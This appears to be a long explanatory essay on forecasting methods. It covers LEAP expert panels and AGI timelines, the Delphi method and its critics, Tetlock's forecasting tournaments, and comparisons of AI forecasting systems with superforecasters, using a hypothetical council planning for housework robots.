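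The comparison groups allow a test of Sackman's claim about laymen. In the first three waves, experts expected faster progress than the public on most questions. For example, the median expert thought generative AI would assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the median member of the public thought 10%. Murphy and colleagues checked whether careless answers from the public could explain such gaps. They found that members of the public who had forecast accurately in other studies did not systematically expect more or less progress than those who had not. But the experts' and public's forecasts overlapped heavily, and a randomly chosen expert predicted faster progress than a randomly chosen member of the public only 16% more often than chance.

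LEAP can also partly test the claim about vested interests. People from industry gave much the same forecasts as economists and think-tank researchers, and most of the panel expected slower progress than the heads of the leading AI companies did. The forecasts therefore show little sign that industry members were promoting their field. But some groups had about 60 people, so a modest bias could go undetected, and people from all four professions may gain when others take AI seriously.

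Panellists also spend longer on their answers than those in the Delphi studies Sackman reviewed. The median expert took 44 minutes per survey, and experts' written explanations averaged 92 words. Superforecasters wrote more, and almost half of their explanations were longer than 100 words. These explanations let readers see the reasoning behind a forecast, which Sackman found missing from most Delphi reports.

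Murphy and colleagues usually report the median of the experts' middle estimates. They also combine the full forecasts, because a median doesn't show how uncertain each expert is or how much the experts disagree. The variance of a combined forecast is the average variance within each person's forecast plus the variance between people's average forecasts. Across LEAP's questions, these two parts made up 49% and 51% of the total. Someone who consulted a single expert, even one who was honest about being uncertain, would miss about half of the variation.

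### The 2026 results

LEAP asked about AGI in its eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system also had to cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

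The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century. Multiplying the 80% chance that it does by the 50% chance that it then arrives by 2050 gives an overall chance of about 40% by that date. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional forecast reaches 62.5%, which happens around 2057 if the probability rises steadily between 2050 and 2065. These figures are approximate because medians from separate questions do not combine exactly.

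Grace and colleagues' respondents gave an even chance by 2047 of something that sounds harder than LEAP's system, since their definition also covered physical tasks. But LEAP's system has to be on sale and the panel has to recognise it, whereas Grace and colleagues asked only when theirs would be feasible. Because the surveys differed in their questions as well as their respondents, the dates alone don't show how much of the difference comes from the choice of people.

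A standing panel is better at showing whether opinions have changed, because researchers can compare the same people's answers. In 2025 and 2026, LEAP asked how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as the credit card, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89 and the public's from 7.18 to 7.25. New members cannot account for these changes. But only 264 experts and superforecasters completed both surveys, about two-thirds of the original panel, and Bedford's experience suggests that people who leave may hold different views from those who stay.

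The tenth wave, in June and July 2026, included questions well outside AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expects 1.65 million deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 if AI progress is slow, and 500,000 if it is rapid. The corresponding forecasts for American life expectancy in 2100 are 85 and 95 years. Sackman's complaint about matching skills to questions applies here, because none of the panel's four professional categories is epidemiology or demography. Many panellists wrote that deaths from these diseases depend on poverty and poor health systems, which most of them do not study.

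### Two disputes over LEAP

Murphy and colleagues first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, posted on a discussion forum in November 2025, objected that the experts had answered a different question. The experts had predicted what share of the panel would choose the "rapid" description at the end of 2030.

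The two figures can differ greatly. One expert may be certain that progress will be moderate but expect 23% of colleagues to call it rapid. Another may see a 23% chance that progress will be so rapid that every colleague calls it that, and a 77% chance that none will. Both would answer 23%, though the first thinks rapid progress will not happen. The institute accepted the criticism and revised both the report and the announcement. But the panel's opinion still decides the outcome of this question, as it does for the one about AGI, so the researchers who choose the forecasters also choose the judges.

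The other dispute was over the institute's summary of the fifth wave, which called superforecasters the "most bullish" group about automated forecasting. Their median date for AI to beat a superforecaster benchmark was 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objected that many people who gave early dates had also argued that the result would mean little because the test favoured machines. The institute's full report included this reservation, but its blog post said only that the result's significance was "debated".

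Good Judgment has an interest in the argument because it sells superforecasters' forecasts, and the superforecasters have an interest too. Their prediction that machines would soon pass a test based on their own performance does not look like self-promotion, but their reasons why passing would not count for much might. Those reasons were in the written explanations, without which readers would have seen only the predicted date.

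### Knowing AI and knowing how to forecast

Grace and colleagues concede that their respondents have no known special skill at forecasting, but reply that AI researchers can still make educated guesses about their own field and that their answers should be one part of a wider body of evidence. This defence is reasonable but more modest than Helmer and Rescher's, which required a record of successful prediction.

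Expertise in AI and skill at forecasting are different, and neither guarantees the other. An AI researcher may know why a method works and which obstacles remain. A good forecaster knows how often similar expectations have come true, and can tell a 60% chance from an 80% one. Superforecasters earned their name mainly on short-range geopolitical questions, so their record is only indirect evidence of how well they can forecast AI in 2050.

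On LEAP, superforecasters and experts have mostly agreed, and the small gap between them has varied in direction. In the first three waves, superforecasters expected slightly less progress than experts. In the eighth, they gave earlier dates than experts for both AGI and AI systems that succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. They had also revised their view of AI's importance about twice as much as experts had. Superforecasters may have responded better to new evidence, or they may have started too low. These comparisons do not show which group has been more accurate.

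For its housework question, the council could ask engineers what the machines will be able to do, care managers whether people would have one at home, and experienced forecasters for the probability. It should report each group's answers separately before combining them. In a 1973 study of the artificial heart, Jean-Claude Derian and Françoise Morize found distinct clusters of opinion within their panel that an average would have hidden, and argued that a decision-maker should know how researchers, clinicians and surgeons differed.

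## Questioning a panel in rounds

The council could report the first answers it gets from engineers, care managers and forecasters. Delphi researchers instead sent their panel more questionnaires, because they thought experts might improve their answers by learning what the others thought. Experts usually share their views in a meeting, but *Delphi* (Dalkey, 1967) lists three drawbacks. The person who talks most tends to sway the group, whether or not they know most. Much of the discussion has little to do with the problem, and groups push their members to compromise.

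Delphi is meant to reduce these effects. Panellists answer privately, which keeps anyone from dominating, and the researcher controls what they learn about each other's views. At the end the researcher calculates a group answer, normally the median, so the panellists do not have to agree on one.

### Seven people and one question

Suppose the council asks seven people in what year 10% of households with a member over 75 will first have a robot that does both the laundry and the washing-up. If the answers are sorted from earliest to latest, the second and sixth can serve as the ends of the interquartile range.

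| Panellist | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotics engineer | 2031 | 2034 | 2036 |
| Appliance maker | 2034 | 2036 | 2042 |
| Software engineer | 2036 | 2038 | 2044 |
| Economist | 2040 | 2040 | 2045 |
| Forecaster | 2045 | 2043 | 2045 |
| Community nurse | 2055 | 2050 | 2050 |
| Care manager | 2080 | 2070 | 2060 |
| **Median** | 2040 | 2040 | 2045 |
| **Interquartile range** | 2034–2055 | 2036–2050 | 2042–2050 |

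After the first round, the researcher sends everyone the median and the range and invites them to revise their answers. The robotics engineer and the care manager, whose answers fall outside the range, must also give reasons. The engineer writes that prototypes already fold laundry in test flats. The care manager writes that most clients live in small old flats and replace an appliance only when it breaks.

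In the second round, six people move towards the median, where the economist already is. The median stays at 2040 because nobody crosses it. The range narrows from 21 years to 14, although the panel has not yet seen either reason.

The researcher then circulates the reasons. The appliance maker, the software engineer and the economist had not thought about the size of the flats, and all three move their estimates past 2040. The median is now 2045 and the range is only eight years. In a fourth round the panel could consider replies to the reasons, for instance that the council might rent out smaller machines.

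The panel's answers narrowed the first time because members saw a number, and the second time partly because they learned about housing. A council that receives only the final median and range can't distinguish these causes. It also can't see that the engineer's and the care manager's answers still differ by 24 years.

### The six panels of 1964

Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people for the study that made the method famous, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Thirty-five of them worked at RAND and seven more were RAND consultants. Gordon and Helmer divided the respondents among six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. Each panel received four questionnaires about two months apart, and an average of 14 or 15 panelists replied in each round.

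In the first round, Gordon and Helmer asked the science panel to list inventions that the world urgently needed and that seemed feasible within 50 years, but not to predict dates. They condensed the answers into 49 items. In the second round, panellists said how likely each item was to arrive in each of several periods. The researchers used these answers to estimate the year by which each panellist thought an item's chance of having arrived would reach 50%.

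Gordon and Helmer found the answers on ten items close enough to announce a consensus and invite objections. They pursued 17 of the other 39. In the third round they asked panellists to explain unusually early or late dates, and in the fourth they sent out the majority view with the minority's reasons for rejecting it.

| Item | Round 2 median (range) | Round 3 median (range) | Round 4 median (range) |
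|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical control of heredity | 1993 (1982–2033) | 2000 (1989–2015) | 2000 (1990–2010) |
| Drugs that change personality | 2050 (1984–2050) | 2000 (1980–2033) | 1983 (1980–2000) |

The panel's median date for personality drugs moved 67 years earlier in two rounds. It moved earlier even after everyone had read a minority's objections that research had barely begun and that a hostile public would cause delays. Some panellists also left while others joined, and Gordon and Helmer reworded the item each time. They thought the clearer wording had helped to narrow the range of dates, but they were even less sure what had moved the median.

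When four of the panels answered a question more than once, the final range was typically five-eighths as wide as the first. This figure makes the method look more effective than it was, because it leaves out questions that the researchers dropped. Some of those had drawn widely scattered answers, and Gordon and Helmer acknowledged they could not guess whether more rounds would have brought agreement. On a direct link between brain and computer, the science panel's final range still ran from 1990 to "never".

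Events between rounds can also change panelists' opinions. In June 1963 and again in January 1964, the war panel estimated the chance of a major war within ten years. Between those dates, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. Nobody who answered both times raised their estimate, and the median reduction was a fifth. Gordon and Helmer thought the long gaps between rounds might have caused some genuine changes of opinion.

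Even after several rounds, the panelists' answers varied widely. The middle half of the dates given for an event spanned, on average, about as many years as remained until the median date. If the median was 2000, 36 years away, the middle half ran from about 1988 to 2024.

### Testing the method on known answers

Nobody could check most of the 1964 forecasts for decades, so Dalkey tested the method on questions with known answers. In *An Experimental Study of Group Opinion*, Dalkey (1969) asked students from the University of California, Los Angeles, for almanac facts, such as how many telephones Africa had in 1965. The students rarely knew the answer, but they knew enough to estimate it. When they answered again after seeing the group's median and quartiles, the median moved closer to the truth on 89 questions, moved further from it on 51, and stayed the same on 80.

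Dalkey also found a reason for the improvement. Students who kept their first answers tended to be more accurate than those who changed them. When the others moved towards the group, they brought its average closer to the answers of those who hadn't changed, and so usually closer to the truth. But the students' changes depended much more on their distance from the median than on their distance from the right answer. Groups that started very close to the truth tended to get worse.

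In one experiment, students whose answers fell outside the interquartile range explained their reasons, and the whole group read the explanations. Their group answers improved no more than those of students who saw only the numbers. This is a problem for Delphi, since the exchange of reasons is much of what distinguishes it from a repeated poll. But students guessing the number of telephones in Africa have little relevant knowledge to share, and a panel of specialists might learn more from one another.

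Some of the convergence that researchers credit to Delphi may come from people thinking again. Dalkey reports an earlier experiment, from 1964, in which Brown and Helmer-Hirschberg gave 23 people the usual feedback on 20 questions and asked 11 others only to reconsider, without reminding them of their first answers. The two groups converged by similar amounts on all but two questions, and the second group was just as accurate. Feedback did have some effect, though. The group that received it always ended with a range of answers inside its original range, while the other group did so on only 13 of the 20 questions.

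The evidence against meetings was weaker than Delphi's advocates suggested. Dalkey had ten graduate students answer 20 questions, half by questionnaire and half by discussion. Questionnaires gave the better answer on 13 and discussion on seven, a difference that chance could easily produce. Sackman complained that Dalkey had chosen the discussion leaders at random, which is a poor way to run a meeting. In Campbell's study of economic forecasts, where Delphi had a clearer advantage, the meetings had no leaders at all. Sackman also cited a 1970 study by J. A. Farquhar in which people estimating the work needed for a software project did substantially better face to face.

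Unlike forecasts, almanac questions have answers that somebody already knows. For *Comparison of Group Judgment Techniques with Short-Range Predictions and Almanac Questions*, Dalkey and Brown (1971) therefore asked 151 students in eight groups about economic, political and population figures up to six months ahead. They obtained usable outcomes for 32 questions. Between the first round and the second, 45 group answers improved, 14 got worse and 69 did not change.

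The answers improved after feedback, but only slightly. In the four groups that gave a single figure for each question, the typical group answer was wrong by a factor of about 2.7 before feedback and 2.6 after it. Meanwhile, the students' answers moved much closer together. On 29 of the 32 questions, the group's error grew relative to the spread of its answers, typically by a factor of 1.8. Dalkey and Brown called this overconvergence.

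If the robots arrive in 2053, the council's panel will have improved its median forecast over the three rounds, from 13 years off the correct date to eight. But its range will have narrowed from 2034–2055, which includes the correct year, to 2042–2050, which doesn't. A council that took the narrower range as a sign of greater certainty would be worse off than if it had stopped after the first questionnaire.

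Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed experiments on Delphi in 1999. Delphi groups did better than a simple pooling of independent answers in 12 studies and worse in two, with two ties. They did better than ordinary meetings in five studies and worse in one, with two ties. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi did better than other structured group methods. They warned that the laboratory versions differed from the original method in important ways, such as the panellists' expertise and the feedback they received, and thought that a Delphi run as its inventors intended might do better.

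These counts support using rounds instead of an ordinary meeting or a single poll. They do not show how large the advantage is, since a study with a gain as small as Dalkey and Brown's can count as a win. They also do not show that a narrow final range indicates accuracy.

### Sackman and the point of light

Sackman called Delphi's consensus "specious" and compared it to an experiment that the psychologist Muzafer Sherif published in 1936. Sherif put people in a dark room with one fixed point of light. The light seems to drift because the eye has nothing to compare it with. People who watched alone gave different estimates of how far it moved. When they then watched in groups of two or three and heard each other's estimates, they soon settled on a common figure. Sherif could also shift their estimates by telling them they were guessing too low.

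Delphi panels typically converge in three or four rounds, about as many as Sherif's groups needed, and Sackman argued that the cause was the same. First-round answers can be far apart: in one study of computer services for the home, panellists' estimates of the average value of a transaction ran from one cent to $100. Panellists who then see the median have in effect been told the correct answer, especially as they know that the researcher will publish a median as the group's best estimate. Sackman noted Dalkey's finding that showing panellists only the medians produced as much agreement as showing them medians with reasons.

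The procedure also makes dissent more work, because only panellists whose answers fall outside the range have to justify them in writing. Sackman thought that by the third or fourth round, even stubborn panellists might give in to spare everyone another questionnaire.

Sackman gave the example of a seven-member panel that agreed on a wrong answer when forecasting the American presidential election of 1952. After four rounds the panel unanimously chose Adlai Stevenson, but Dwight Eisenhower won by a landslide. One mistaken forecast in a two-man race is weak evidence of how often Delphi fails.

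Sherif's experiment is only partly comparable to a Delphi panel. His light did not move, so nobody in the room knew anything that could have improved the others' estimates. Members of a Delphi panel may each know something useful, and Dalkey's students did move towards the truth as well as towards the median. But Sherif's experiment still shows that people can converge without learning anything, so convergence alone is poor evidence of accuracy.

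Gordon and Helmer had conceded part of this ten years earlier. They wrote that feedback exposes panellists to a "milder form of anonymous social pressure" than a meeting does. They also partly accepted the objection that their use of medians was unfair to a person with an unusual view, who might turn out to be right. Their remedy was to insist that the minority give reasons and to let the panel criticise those reasons, even if that took another round. They admitted they had not done enough of this.

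Sackman thought genuine consensus came from people learning from each other and arguing opposing cases. By that standard, none of the agreement the council's panel reached in the second round was genuine, but some of the agreement it reached in the third round was.

### The defenders and the policy Delphi

Several of Delphi's supporters answered Sackman in 1975. Peter Goldschmidt agreed that researchers had run many poor Delphi studies but argued that this did not show that the method itself was unsound. His argument is fair for vague questions and careless selection of experts, which a better researcher can avoid. It is less convincing for medians, because the standard procedure includes sending them back to the panel.

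Joseph Coates argued that Sackman had judged Delphi by the wrong standard. He thought its value came from making people think harder about a complicated issue and question their assumptions, and had little to do with producing reliable data. Harold Linstone and Murray Turoff took a similar view in their handbook of the same year, which defined Delphi as a way of structuring communication in a group so that the group can deal with a complex problem. Their definition does not mention consensus or prediction.

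Coates defends Delphi by giving up much of its claim to forecast. A council might well learn more about housework robots from three rounds of argument than from a single poll, but that does not give it a reason to trust the panel's date of 2045.

Turoff had already designed a version that did not need agreement. In his policy Delphi, which he described in 1970, the researcher looks for the strongest opposing views on what to do, using a panel that includes informed advocates of the different sides. The panelists rate each proposal for desirability and feasibility, and each argument for importance and their confidence in its validity. They then see where the ratings split and explain why. If half the panel thinks a proposal is excellent and half thinks it is terrible, that split is a useful finding that the median would hide.

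Parts of this were present in 1964. Gordon and Helmer asked the war panel to judge 42 proposals for preventing war by how desirable, effective and likely they were. The automation panel did the same for ten remedies for unemployment, and the three sets of ratings were highly correlated. The remedies panellists wanted were also the ones they expected to work and thought governments would adopt. Good policies may be more likely to be adopted, but hopeful panellists would have produced the same pattern. Asking about desirability separately at least lets readers see the correlation.

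A policy Delphi would suit the council's question of whether to pay for robots better than the question of when they will come. Some care managers fear that clients would lose their only regular visitor, while some accountants want to cut home visits. Showing them the median in another round would not settle their disagreement, because it is about more than dates.

### Delphi among AI researchers

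Researchers applied Delphi to AI very early. In *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*, Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973) described products that might result from progress in the field. They then ran a Delphi in which AI experts estimated separate dates for each product's prototype and commercial version, and judged whether its uses were possible and desirable. Asking for separate dates improved on many of the 1964 questions, which left panellists to guess whether they were dating a prototype or a product on sale.

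Later AI forecasters used a different part of the paper, a poll that Firschein and colleagues had reprinted. The British AI researcher Donald Michie had asked 67 computer scientists in 1972 when machines would reach adult human intelligence. According to Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed the history of AI forecasts for the funder Open Philanthropy, 27% said within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later. By 1992, the first group's forecast was clearly wrong.

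Michie's poll had a single round. AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* reports that a dataset of AI predictions also lists a survey by Firschein and Coles, apparently because somebody entered Michie's poll a second time under their names. Muehlhauser knew of no other expert survey about human-level AI until 2005. The AI forecasters who rediscovered the paper had a Delphi study but used it mainly as a source for an ordinary poll.

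In 2020, Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues clearly drew on RAND's method when they used Delphi to set a research agenda for AI forecasting. The agenda, *Forecasting AI Progress*, shares its title with the 2019 survey described earlier. It cites Helmer's *Analysis of the Future: The Delphi Method*, as well as Delphi studies that set research priorities for school nursing and art therapy. So at least some AI forecasters knew the older work and used the method under its original name. But their panel was choosing what the field should study and, like the medical panels, did not forecast events.

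More recent Delphi designs use AI in the procedure itself, for example by having generative models help a panel reach agreement. This makes rounds faster, but it does not address Sackman's objection that a director could shift a panel's opinion by choosing which arguments to send back. A model that summarises the arguments could shift it in the same way. If models also replace the panellists, their agreement is even weaker evidence, because models trained on much of the same text are likely to share mistakes.

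### The tournament that did not converge

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave its participants far more opportunity to change each other's minds than most Delphi panels did. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 forecasters, who estimated the chances of catastrophe and human extinction from AI, nuclear war, engineered diseases and other causes. About half were superforecasters and half were experts, many of whom specialised in one of these dangers.

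In a post written with the institute, Hadshar describes the four stages the forecasters went through. They first made forecasts alone and then worked in teams, where they could revise their numbers and written explanations. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* explains that the organisers offered prizes for good explanations. For questions about the distant future, they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other forecasters' answers, because forecasters could not wait until 2100 to be paid.

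Like Delphi, the tournament had participants make repeated estimates and exchange reasons, though this similarity alone does not show that the organisers took these methods from RAND. Unlike Delphi panellists, participants argued directly with their teammates and had money at stake. If Delphi panels had failed to agree only because they lacked time or incentives to consider each other's reasons, the tournament should have produced more agreement.

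*Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger and colleagues, 2023) reports "minimal convergence of beliefs", with the largest disagreements about AI. The median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Karger and colleagues said the most pressing question for later research was why the experts' much higher estimates had moved the superforecasters so little.

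Over the course of the tournament, the spread of the superforecasters' median estimates for the date of advanced AI shrank by 38%, while the experts' spread grew by 35%. The superforecasters' figure is close to the three-eighths by which ranges typically shrank in 1964, although the measures of spread are different. Months of discussion can also drive people further apart, as happened with the experts, perhaps because they discover that colleagues they thought they agreed with have different reasons.

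The lack of agreement is some evidence that the participants did not simply conform the way Sherif's subjects did, but it does not show that they reasoned well. People can hold on to a number because they have considered the other side and found it weak, or because they have spent months defending it to their team. At least one group must be badly wrong about how likely a catastrophe is given the available evidence, since that evidence can't justify both 3% and 0.38%.

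The Forecasting Research Institute tried again on a smaller scale in April and May 2023. It recruited 11 people who were sceptical about the danger from AI, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 who were worried, and asked them to find out what caused their disagreement. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the median sceptic's estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the median worried participant's fell from 25% to 20%. The groups were still so far apart that a single median for all 22 people would have reflected the views of hardly any of them.

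The council should publish its own panel's first-round answers beside the final ones, and record who changed their minds and which argument persuaded them. If it can recruit enough people, it should also ask some of them to reconsider without seeing anyone else's answers, as in Brown and Helmer-Hirschberg's experiment. If this group's answers converge as much as everyone else's, the council has little reason to think that the panel learned anything about robots from the feedback.

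## Scoring forecasters in tournaments

The council could question its panel about housework robots for years without learning whether any member forecasts well, because a question that resolves in the 2040s gives no feedback until then. A forecasting tournament asks many questions that resolve within weeks or months, requires a numerical probability for each, and scores every participant. After a year the organisers know who has done well and can give their forecasts more weight.

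RAND's panels never collected the records of successful prediction that Helmer and Rescher had asked for in 1959. The psychologist Philip Tetlock did.

### Tetlock's political experts

As Harford recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026), Tetlock noticed in the 1980s that respected analysts often disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going, and wondered what "expert" meant if they could differ so much. By 2003 he had collected forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. The experts typically gave a probability for each of three outcomes, such as a country's defence spending rising, falling or staying about the same. They produced about 82,000 probabilities, which writers usually count as some 28,000 forecasts because most came in threes.

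Tetlock compared the experts with simple rules and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). One rule gave each of the three answers the same probability, as if a chimpanzee were choosing by throwing darts. The average expert did about as well as this rule. Other rules predicted that recent trends would continue, and Tetlock found no subject in which the experts clearly beat these rules. Even the best human forecasters accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in outcomes, compared with almost half for formal statistical models. About 15% of the events that experts called impossible happened, and about a quarter of those they called certain did not.

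These results partly support Sackman's view of experts, though they are based on accuracy, while most of his evidence concerned agreement. Specialists did no better in their own field than experts from other fields. Undergraduates who had read only a short briefing did worse than both groups, so some knowledge helped, even if further specialisation added little.

Experts who explained everything by one big theory forecast less accurately than those who drew on many ideas and doubted all of them. Since some people were reliably better, an organiser could try to find them.

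### The intelligence tournament of 2011 to 2015

The intelligence research agency IARPA tested this on a large scale. From 2011 it paid five university-based teams to forecast the same events, such as whether Serbia would become an official candidate for EU membership by the end of that year. It asked nearly 500 questions over four years, most of which took between a month and a year to resolve. Each team could recruit and organise its forecasters as it liked.

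Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and Don Moore led the Good Judgment Project. They recruited thousands of volunteers and randomly assigned them to different conditions to measure the effect of each condition.

| What the project did | Compared with | Reported gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gave about an hour's training in probability and common biases | Untrained volunteers | 6–11%, depending on the year |
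| Put people in online teams | Volunteers working alone | 23% in the first year |
| Put the best 2% together in elite teams | The same people's results a year earlier | About 50% |

A gain of 10% would reduce a Brier score of 0.20 to 0.18. That is small, but the training takes only an hour. The figures for training and ordinary teams are the most trustworthy, because the project assigned forecasters to them at random. The figure for the elite teams combines several effects, since their members had very able colleagues, knew that the project had selected them, and worked very hard.

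The elite teams were made up of the first superforecasters, about 60 people chosen after the first year. If their results had been luck, they should have fallen back towards the average in the second year, but they did not. In a typical year about 70% of superforecasters stayed in the top 2% and 30% did not, so a single year's ranking does contain some luck.

The project's combined forecasts beat those of IARPA's control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. IARPA then dropped the other four teams.

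### Weighting the forecasts and making them bolder

The project combined its volunteers' forecasts with a formula that gave more weight to people with good records and to recent forecasts. It then pushed the average away from 50%, a step called extremising.

Suppose four people forecast whether the council will sign a contract to rent robots by the end of the year. The first and third updated their forecasts today, and the other two updated theirs a month ago.

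| Forecaster | Forecast | Weight for record | Weight for recency | Combined weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 70% | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| C | 60% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 50% | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |

The plain average is 65%. The weighted average is (3 × 80 + 70 + 60 + 50) ÷ 6, or 70%. A common formula for extremising turns a probability *p* into *p*ᵃ ÷ (*p*ᵃ + (1 − *p*)ᵃ), where *a* sets how far the probability moves from 50%. If *a* is 2, then 70% becomes 0.49 ÷ (0.49 + 0.09), or about 84%. The same formula turns 30% into 16% and leaves 50% unchanged.

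A combined forecast of 84% can be justified even though nobody in the group gave that number, because people often hold different evidence. Suppose two forecasters both start at 50%. One hears that the council has set aside money, the other hears that the supplier has passed its safety inspection, and each moves to 70%. If the two clues are independent, someone who knew both would multiply the two odds of 7 to 3 and get 49 to 9, or 84%. Averaging the forecasts gives only 70% because each person is cautious about what they do not know.

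If both forecasters had read the same newspaper article, 70% would be right and extremising would make the forecast worse. Extremising therefore helps less with teams that have already shared what they know. It also worsens the score when the forecast is wrong. If the council does not sign, a forecast of 70% scores 0.49 and one of 84% scores about 0.71.

Delphi panels also tended to sound more certain after their answers were processed, because the range narrowed between rounds. Tournament organisers, however, know the outcomes of resolved questions, so they can try several values of *a* on them and keep the one that would have scored best. The 1964 researchers had no way to check how much narrowing was justified.

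A recent contest between AI programs illustrates the value of weighting forecasters by their record. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares teams of forecasting bots with professional human forecasters on Metaculus, using a score in which zero means a tie. A team of the ten best bots scored −0.26, and a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

### What tournaments kept from Delphi

Like Delphi panellists, tournament participants usually make their own estimates, learn what others think and then revise. A formula then combines their answers. One group in the Good Judgment Project worked alone but could see the spread of other people's forecasts, much as a Delphi panellist does. Teams whose members could argue with each other did better. Dalkey had worried that talkative people would dominate a discussion, but these teams met online, and the project taught them to question one another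 politely.

Delphi panellists answered anonymously, which protected them from pressure but also meant that nobody could hold them to their answers. Tournaments removed part of that anonymity. Forecasters may use a pseudonym, but their score stays attached to it from question to question.

A Delphi panellist could avoid extra work by moving towards the median, whereas a tournament forecaster who disagrees with the others and turns out to be right rises in the ranking and has more influence next time. The Brier score also rewards honesty about uncertainty. People who believe an event has a 70% chance can expect a score of 0.21 if they say so, and a worse score of 0.25 if they say 90% to sound decisive.

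### From months to decades

Tournaments show who is good at forecasting questions that resolve within about a year. People who want to know when AGI will arrive need forecasts that look ten or thirty years ahead, and they often turn to the same forecasters.

There is a reasonable argument that superforecasters' skill extends to longer-range questions. They did well on subjects as different as elections, wars and commodity prices, so their skill must be partly general. They tend to start with how often similar things have happened, change their minds in small steps and avoid claiming certainty. These habits don't obviously stop being useful when the deadline is further away.

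Part of tournament forecasters' skill probably depends on short time horizons. Most things stay as they are over three months, so the status quo is a much better guide than it is over thirty years. A forecaster who follows the news diligently can also correct a forecast many times before the question closes. Forecasters also improve by seeing their mistakes, and few people can wait decades to learn that they were overconfident.

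Tetlock's own evidence is mixed. In his first study, the experts' accuracy fell towards chance at about five years. In 2023 he and three colleagues published a study of expert forecasts made in 1988 and 1997, looking up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. Accuracy also fell faster with time for border changes, where specialists had no advantage at short range.

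So some people can forecast some things 25 years ahead, but this gives only limited support to long-range AI forecasts. The researchers deliberately chose matters that change slowly and rarely, unlike AI. The people with the advantage were also specialists, while tournaments mostly pick out generalists. Nobody yet knows how well superforecasters do over 25 years, because the project chose the first of them only in 2012.

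Forecasters have no track record on AGI because, as Sarma and colleagues point out, no forecast of its arrival has ever been resolved. If AGI arrived in 2034, someone who had given it a 60% chance by 2035 would score better than someone who had given it 30%, but one outcome would not be enough to tell which of them had reasoned better.

Sarma and colleagues recommend tournaments on intermediate milestones. These would at least give AI forecasters a track record on AI, where superforecasters have so far tended to underestimate progress. They would not test the last step of the argument, from the milestones to AGI, because a forecaster could be right about every benchmark for ten years and still be wrong about what the benchmarks imply.

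### AI systems enter the tournament

Scored questions also made it possible to compare people with machines. The best-known comparison is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. Half of the 500 questions in each round are "dataset" questions, which a program generates from sources such as share prices and economic statistics. The other half are "market" questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. Epoch AI notes that the questions are about events that have not yet happened, so the answers cannot have leaked into a model's training data.

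Claims that AI systems matched superforecasters appeared before live results supported them. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) described a system whose results on ForecastBench questions were statistically indistinguishable from those of superforecasters. But the test used questions that had already resolved, so a system that searches the web may find the outcome.

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported live results. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, uses several language models to search for information, make forecasts and review each other's reasoning. A test of the hypothesis that this system was exactly as accurate as the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, meaning that if the two were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed about 41%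 of the time. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16.

A high p-value does not prove that two forecasters are equal, since a small or noisy sample can also produce one. The institute was careful to say "likely". Cassi's system was also the first AI system that the institute reported as ranking above the superforecasters' median on market questions. The institute considers these questions the better test of human-like skill, because dataset questions reward looking up large amounts of data.

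### The human score from 2024

*Not So Fast*, from Good Judgment, the company that grew out of Tetlock's project, objected that the race had ended two years earlier. The company has a commercial interest in the result, but its main point is correct. The superforecasters answered ForecastBench's questions once, in July 2024, while developers have kept improving their systems. The AI systems have mostly answered different questions, so the institute has to adjust for each set's difficulty. It acknowledges that this extrapolation grows less reliable with time.

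The company also complained that the superforecasters had worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. This probably worsened their score, given the 23% gain from teams in the Good Judgment Project. ForecastBench therefore compares machines with the pooled answers of talented individuals, rather than with the elite teams that made superforecasters famous.

The institute announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, which would replace the old baseline. Good Judgment fears that the new baseline will become outdated just as the old one did if people again answer only once and work alone.

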